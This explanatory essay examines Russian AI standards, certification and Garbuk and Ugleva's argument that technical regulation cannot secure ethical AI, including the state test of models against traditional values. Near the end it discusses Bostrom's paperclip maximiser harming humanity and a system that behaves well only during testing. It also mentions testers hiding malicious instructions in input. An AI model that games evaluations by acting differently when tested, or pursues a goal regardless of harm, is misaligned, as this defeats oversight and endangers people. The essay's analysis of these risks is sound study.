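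In March 2025 Garbuk presented a report on managing the quality of AI-based information systems to a working group of the Russian Institute of Standardization. He said the work would produce representative estimates of quality and objective decisions about whether a system may be used under given conditions. According to the Russian Institute of Standardization (2025), members praised it for reducing the labour of certification, making quality estimates more accurate and speeding up the development of standards. The institute gives no figures for these gains. It says the main results were included in the AI standards programme to 2030, in which it takes part.

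The number of standards has grown. TC 164 had 40 approved documents at the end of 2022, and Anton Shalaev, the head of Rosstandart, put the number of Russian AI standards at about 150 in June 2025, according to TASS's *Russia among world leaders in standardization of AI technologies*.

Shalaev has also given the official version of the policy, telling TASS that other countries standardise the technologies, whereas Russia tests them for specific cases. In August 2026 he repeated in a *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* interview, *The Head of Rosstandart, Shalaev, on Raising Quality through GOSTs*, that Russia standardises methods of testing AI and not the technologies themselves. The similarity to Garbuk's position is not a coincidence, since the two wrote an article together in 2021 on the future structure of national AI standards.

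Shalaev's statement fairly describes the road and medical test standards, but it oversimplifies the collection as a whole. The list in the white papers includes a classification of AI systems, general technical requirements for automated driving and technical requirements for adaptive learning products in schools. None of these is a test method, although a tester may well need them.

### What was voluntary and what was binding in late 2026

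A Russian national standard is voluntary unless a law, a technical regulation or a contract refers to it. There can therefore be 150 standards but very few duties to test anything. According to Ershova, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said in February 2026 that the government was working on five to seven areas where AI needed legislation.

FSTEC's Order No. 117 of April 2025 already requires the organisations it covers to protect information when they use AI. It also permits "trusted" AI technologies in security monitoring. But no register of these technologies exists, as Vladimir Los points out in the slides *On the Formation of a Domestic System for Certifying AI Technologies*, so an organisation cannot look up which products qualify.

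In July 2026, parliament passed a law on support for AI development, listed in HSE University's publications catalogue as 243-FZ of 26 July. The law affects AI testing, but in a way that has little to do with Garbuk's argument. It creates the categories of "sovereign" and "national" models, which must comply with Russian law and with traditional spiritual and moral values, as CNews reported in *Russian AI Will Be Checked for Spirituality and Morality* (2026). In August, officials and companies agreed that independent laboratories from an approved list would check whether models comply with these values, and that the digital ministry would make the final decision.

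A model could pass such a check and still miss a tumour. According to BFM.ru's *AI in Russia Can Be Checked for Spirituality and Morality* (2026), the check is voluntary, but a favourable result opens access to state support, including public procurement. It may therefore be close to obligatory for developers who depend on government contracts.

A draft decree amending Government Resolution No. 418 of 2008 would also expand the digital ministry's powers, making it the central body for AI regulation, chiefly for safety. CNews' *Russians Will Be Saved from the Dangerous AI of Ozon and Wildberries* (2026) reported that the ministry put the cost to developers, service owners and operators at almost 3 billion roubles and refused to exempt online marketplaces. The decree could have taken effect on 1 October 2026, but in August it was still a draft. Giving the ministry power to regulate AI would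 not by itself oblige a hospital or carmaker to run a test.

By late November companies were proposing independent AI test sites, as *Vedomosti* reported in *Business Proposes Testing Trust in Neural Networks at Independent AI Sites* (2026). The owner of an information system would remain liable for failures in the AI's output, even after a test had confirmed the system was safe. This gives owners less reason to pay for a certificate, but it fits what a certificate can establish, since the owner decides where and how people use the system.

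### Padaryan on requirements that nobody can check

In *Development of Secure Software that Implements AI Technologies* (2026), slides for a forum on trusted AI held on 13 May, Vartan Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov of the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences argue that requirements for trusted systems must rest on existing technology. They say tools must also be available to check the training data, the models and the surrounding software. They add that people already ignore AI initiatives that lack clear criteria and means of verification.

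Padaryan and colleagues' alternative is a draft national standard for another committee, TC 362, which deals with information protection. It would regulate the development process by requiring developers to protect and analyse their data sets, secure the training environment and simulate attacks. One developer had already tried the draft, and they hoped to see it adopted in 2026, which they described as optimistic.

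Garbuk could accept most of this objection, because test standards are supposed to prevent requirements that have no test. Under the 2021–2024 programme, standards were already supposed to remove practical barriers and meet a real demand. The objection applies more strongly to the white papers, which include hopes about food prices.

But if regulators required only what existing tools can check, they could demand acceptable answers about history sooner than some kinds of robustness. In May 2026 the institute's testing platform could handle images, video and tables but did not yet support text classification. The institute also had about 14,000 tasks on history, politics and related subjects, based on official sources close to the Russian state's position. Padaryan and colleagues are right that a certification body should not certify what it cannot test. For a critical application, though,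 a better rule is to keep the safety requirement and withhold the certificate until somebody can check it, so that the system does not go into use untested.

### Los on who would certify

Los, a professor at the Russian State University for the Humanities, presents "questions from an ordinary user". The slides quote the legal definition of certification and add a question mark after "certification body". Los considers AI certification inevitable but finds it unclear whether it will be voluntary or "voluntary-compulsory", a joking Russian term for things that are officially optional but expected in practice, which describes the new checks on values fairly well.

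Los also complains that existing work on AI quality is mostly declaratory and concerned with how systems work inside. This is unfair to TC 164, whose test standards measure outputs, as Los recommends. Los's own proposals for language models have the same difficulties as Garbuk's. One method looks for defects in a model's answers without comparing them with correct answers, and it relies on different kinds of defect occurring independently. In Los's example of supposedly independent defects, 550 answers out of 10,000 have one defect, 500 have another and 50 have both, but independence would give about 28 with both. The error hardly affects the total here, but it shows that dependence is easy to overlook, even for an author who is looking for it.

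The question of who certifies is much harder to dismiss. The 2021–2024 programme aimed to create the technical basis for a Russian system of conformity assessment, but it did not name a body to run one. By the end of 2026 the answers were partial: FSTEC and two other agencies for security tools, the digital ministry for values, and perhaps independent test sites for the rest. A hospital seeking a certificate for software that reads X-rays could find a standard describing the test, but it would have more trouble finding a body whose decision everyone had agreed to accept.

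## What technical standards leave out

Even a certificate that everyone accepted would cover only what the standards require. Garbuk and Ugleva argue that technical requirements alone cannot prevent the ethical harm that AI can do. It is an unusual argument for the chairman of a standards committee to sign, and because the paper is joint work, it belongs to both authors. It runs roughly as follows:

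1. Ethics is a feature of relations between people. A technical system is neither ethical nor unethical in itself, but it can change those relations.
2. AI changes them more than most technologies do, because it takes over tasks that only people used to perform.
3. Ethical harm can arise at every stage of a system's life.
4. Technical regulation deals only with a system's functional characteristics and with breaches of its operating conditions.
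5. Technical regulation therefore cannot prevent ethical harm by itself, and needs an ethical assessment alongside it.

The claim about relations also applies to much simpler devices than AI. Garbuk and Ugleva mention pinhole cameras and smartphones that can secretly record a conversation. People talk differently at dinner if a guest might be recording them, even though nobody thinks the smartphone itself is wicked. AI adds the ability to recognise people by their gait, read their emotions and predict what they will buy.

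### Breaches from data collection to retirement

Russian law already regulates personal data protection quite strictly. Garbuk and Ugleva are more concerned with conduct that may be legal, such as a developer misleading people about why it wants their data or how it will make money from them.

When a state agency or company removes names and secrets from its data so that more developers can work with it, someone may still be able to reconstruct part of what was removed. Suppose a region releases 10,000 anonymous records of treatment for alcoholism, and 300 come from a village where nearly everyone belongs to one religious minority. People could use that figure to discredit the minority even though they can't identify the 300 patients. Garbuk and Ugleva say that no one is legally liable in such cases.

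Garbuk and Ugleva also count badly gathered data and misjudged functional characteristics as breaches at the testing stage. In use, harm can follow when an operator misunderstands what a system can do. For example, a school might expel pupils based on a cheating detector that its developer recommended only for initial screening. Garbuk and Ugleva would blame unqualified use rather than call the detector unethical. When a system reaches the end of its life, the operator may ignore that it is obsolete, the supplier may mislead the operator about how it compares with competing systems, or someone may fail to protect the information it has accumulated.

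These examples support the argument unevenly. Good test standards exist to prevent testers from misjudging functional characteristics, and suppliers lied about their products long before AI. The cases about data are stronger. A program trained on scans that a developer got by deceiving patients will find just as many fractures as one trained on scans that patients gave willingly, so running the two programs on a test data set cannot distinguish them. However, an inspector who read the developer's records might discover the deception, and Garbuk's own 2023 requirements for vehicles cover life-cycle processes. Technical regulation can therefore cover somewhat more than the paper acknowledges.

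### Ethical risks in the standards

The standards do address ethics. According to Garbuk and Ugleva, GOST R 70889, on the life cycle of data, calls for people to consider ethical and social aspects when they create AI systems and decide whether to use them. PNST 840, adapted from an international report, gives an overview of ethical and social problems. PNST 841, a guide to assessing the quality of AI systems, adds freedom from ethical and social risk to the characteristics of quality. It also calls for organisations to identify and resolve ethical problems throughout a system's life.

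This makes ethics part of quality, but a tester cannot count resolved ethical problems the way they can count missed fractures. Garbuk and Ugleva consider the work to be at an early stage. Their main complaint is that no clear rules separate ethical risks from failures of physical safety or information security. PNST 840 includes physical injury and interference in elections among its examples of ethical risk, but ordinary safety requirements exist to prevent physical injury. Garbuk and Ugleva class a faulty search engine that spreads unlawful information and destabilises public opinion as a threat to information security, and interference in elections seems to belong in the same category.

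Because of this confusion, a certification body might check that a hospital's program injures nobody and record the result under ethics. Its report would then appear to cover ethics, although nobody had asked how the developer obtained the scans. A harm can reasonably belong to two categories, as when a developer knowingly sells a dangerous car, but an assessor has to know which requirement each check is supposed to satisfy.

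### Determinism and substantivism

Garbuk and Ugleva argue that a purely technical approach is weak because it rests on a philosophical assumption, technological determinism. They use the term to mean that technology develops by its own logic, that society changes to fit what technology makes possible, and that technology is value-neutral. They argue that, taken literally, this view would let people decide whether to use a technology solely by what it can do.

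Their alternative, technological substantivism, holds that technology has some autonomy but that society's aims also shape it. It also holds that technology has an ethical value of its own, however it is used. If a school installed a camera that reads pupils' emotions, a determinist would ask whether it works and would expect schools to adapt. A substantivist would also ask how a classroom changes when a machine scores every expression, even if the teachers use the scores kindly.

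This seems to contradict the claim that no system is ethical or unethical in itself. The two claims are compatible only if "ethical value" refers to how a technology affects people's relations, not to the machine's moral character. For example, a wall through a city separates neighbours whatever its builders intended, even though the wall itself is not to blame. This is probably the best reading of the paper, though Garbuk and Ugleva do not spell it out.

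The charge of determinism is less convincing. Somebody can reject determinism and still support narrow technical standards, because supporting them requires only a division of labour. An engineer who tests only whether a car's brakes work may believe that cars have ruined cities, and leave that question to planners. According to Garbuk and Ugleva, supporters of the technical approach also object to crediting software with honesty, courage or compassion, which is close to Garbuk and Ugleva's own starting point. The criticism does hold on a practical point, because if engineers leave the ethical questions to others, somebody has to take them up, and Garbuk and Ugleva complain that the public has almost no part in decisions about technology.

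### Two senses of trust

The paper's most useful distinction is between technical and moral reliability. A technically reliable system performs its tasks to a set quality, its developers have used suitable methods, and it has been tested and certified. A morally reliable system is socially acceptable and acts in line with the public good, which depends on the context. Garbuk and Ugleva add that a system can be "trusted" only if its developers and operators also accept responsibility for the consequences. In his 2019 slides, Garbuk treated function, safety and predictability as enough for trust.

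A program can do its task well and still be used for a harmful purpose. In a hypothetical case, an employer buys a camera program to recognise workers leaving a minority's place of worship, and intends to dismiss them. Of the 200 workers who attend, the program recognises 198, in rain or sunshine, while a guard would recognise 160. The program does its task better than a person under all the intended conditions.

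The safety requirement might still rule it out, because Garbuk writes in his slides that a safe system creates no unacceptable threat to bystanders. The program fails this technical requirement if losing a job counts as such a threat, but passes if only physical injury counts. Even a tester who took the broader view would have to know the employer's plan, because the program's outputs would look the same if it were used to open the office door for the same 200 people.

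The program clearly fails in the moral sense. A better test result can mean more harm when the purpose is harmful, and here the program's technical quality causes 38 more people to lose their jobs than if the employer had relied on the guard.

But if most people in the town dislike the minority, a survey might find the program socially acceptable even though it plainly does not serve the good of everyone who lives there. "Social acceptability" therefore has to mean more than popularity.

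### The missing instrument

Garbuk and Ugleva admit that nobody has developed an instrument for assessing trust in AI on criteria acceptable to all humanity. One reason they give is that ordinary language describes goodwill in a machine poorly, so its terms are hard to translate into the language of such systems. This difficulty looks smaller for language models, because developers can give them instructions about conduct in ordinary words, but testers still have to check whether a model follows the instructions.

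The other reason is that every assessment depends partly on how trusting the assessor is. Garbuk and Ugleva say that users relate to a system emotionally and expect it to choose what benefits them, or at least what does the least harm. A survey could measure how many people trust a system in this way, but not whether they are right to, since people also trust swindlers. Garbuk and Ugleva call for a formal method of assessment but do not supply one.

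They do say what its criteria should be like when they discuss value alignment, the problem of fitting the aims and behaviour of AI to human values. Drawing on a 2020 paper by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, they argue that a system should be aligned with principles that society recognises as just, not merely with its instructions or with what people say they want or appear to prefer. These principles should come from an inclusive process that gives no side an arbitrary advantage. Under such a process, the majority in the example town could not simply vote to ignore the minority.

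Garbuk and Ugleva also want to avoid tying AI to present-day morality, since whole societies can make moral mistakes. That is hard to combine with the global consensus they call for, because a consensus could rest on a mistake everyone shares. Their proposal to keep comparing a system's reliability with the public good would at least give people repeated chances to notice such mistakes.

Enforcement is another weakness, as the paper acknowledges. It cites Thilo Hagendorff, who compared 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2020 and concluded that developers face no consequences for departing from them. Experiments also suggest that knowing the guidelines has little effect on developers' decisions. The paper ends by calling for a new profession, the AI ethics specialist, whose most important quality would be bravery. But even a brave specialist will not achieve much if management can overrule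 them, whereas a buyer can at least refuse a product that has no certificate.

### The government's test of values

The government's plan to check "sovereign" and "national" models against traditional values is official policy, not Garbuk's proposal. According to *The Government Has Proposed Criteria for National and Sovereign AI* (*Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, 2026), a sovereign model must be developed entirely in Russia, while a national one may use open-source components if a Russian developer determines its essential characteristics.

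Under the August version of the plan, a developer would first check its own model and submit the results. An accredited laboratory would then review them and could try to make the model break its own rules by hiding malicious instructions in the input, according to SecurityLab's *Russian AI Models Will Have to Pass a Test on Traditional Values* (2026). Officials did not intend to write a new list of values, because Presidential Decree No. 809 already contains the basic concepts. According to SecurityLab, the main unsolved problem was how to turn ideas such as justice and historical memory into measurable criteria. Garbuk and Ugleva had admitted much the same difficulty two years earlier.

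By 30 November the plan had changed. A draft decree gives the work to Padaryan's Institute for System Programming instead of several laboratories, as TV Rain reported in *The Digital Ministry Has Developed Rules for Checking AI Models in Russia* (2026). The institute would compare models' answers with reference data, partly using other neural networks. The decree is due to take effect on 1 March 2027.

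A neural network that grades answers is part of the measuring instrument, and it makes errors. Suppose 95 per cent of a model's answers are acceptable, and the grader correctly judges 95 per cent of the acceptable answers and the same share of the unacceptable ones. It will accept only 90.5 per cent of all the answers, so the model would fail a 92 per cent requirement that it actually meets.

The draft also provides for publishing the test tasks and updating them no more than once a year. Yandex had argued in August that the data set should be open, according to the Moskva news agency's *Yandex Did Not Present a Concept for Checking AI for Spiritual Values* (2026). Openness lets outsiders see what the state counts as a good answer. But if the institute publishes tasks before using them, developers can inflate their models' scores by training on those tasks. Publishing each set after its last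 use would mostly prevent this.

Even a flawless test would measure agreement with values that the state has chosen, rather than moral trust as Garbuk and Ugleva describe it. TV Rain reports that President Putin has said Russian models must be controlled to keep "alien values" from influencing society. This is far from an inclusive process that favours no side. The test also examines a model's answers, while Garbuk and Ugleva are concerned with how AI affects relations between people, so a model could answer every question about justice to the institute's satisfaction and still help the employer draft 198 letters of dismissal.

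### "Machine uprising" and the paperclip scenario

Garbuk and Ugleva say little about catastrophic risk. They contrast "theoretical speculation" about a "machine uprising" with a constructive approach that prevents risks at each stage of a system's life. In their view, the argument over whether AI will bring down civilisation has drawn attention away from rational discussion of ethics.

They nevertheless draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known scenario, in which a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips pursues it at the expense of everything else. In their summary, the system keeps optimising its task, partly by destroying the usual structure of social ties. They conclude that a system that maximises a goal without regard to ethics could seriously harm humanity even if its task was harmless or useful. They mention the scenario next to Heidegger's warning that technology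 leads people to treat one another and nature as raw material. The paperclip scenario illustrates the danger of judging technology by technical success alone, and they do not estimate how likely it is.

A developer who asks about the employer's purpose can refuse the sale because that purpose is bad, but the same question would reveal nothing wrong in the paperclip scenario, because making paperclips is a good purpose. Testers would have to find out how the system would pursue its goal once it had more power than it had in the laboratory. Garbuk and Ugleva say that a properly aligned AI needs objective constraints on unethical behaviour by artificial agents, but they offer no way to test whether such constraints would hold, for instance in a system that behaved well only during testing.

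There are no known statements by Garbuk elsewhere about deception by models or loss of human control. He may well have discussed these subjects in other papers or talks, and this absence is not evidence that he considers the risks small.
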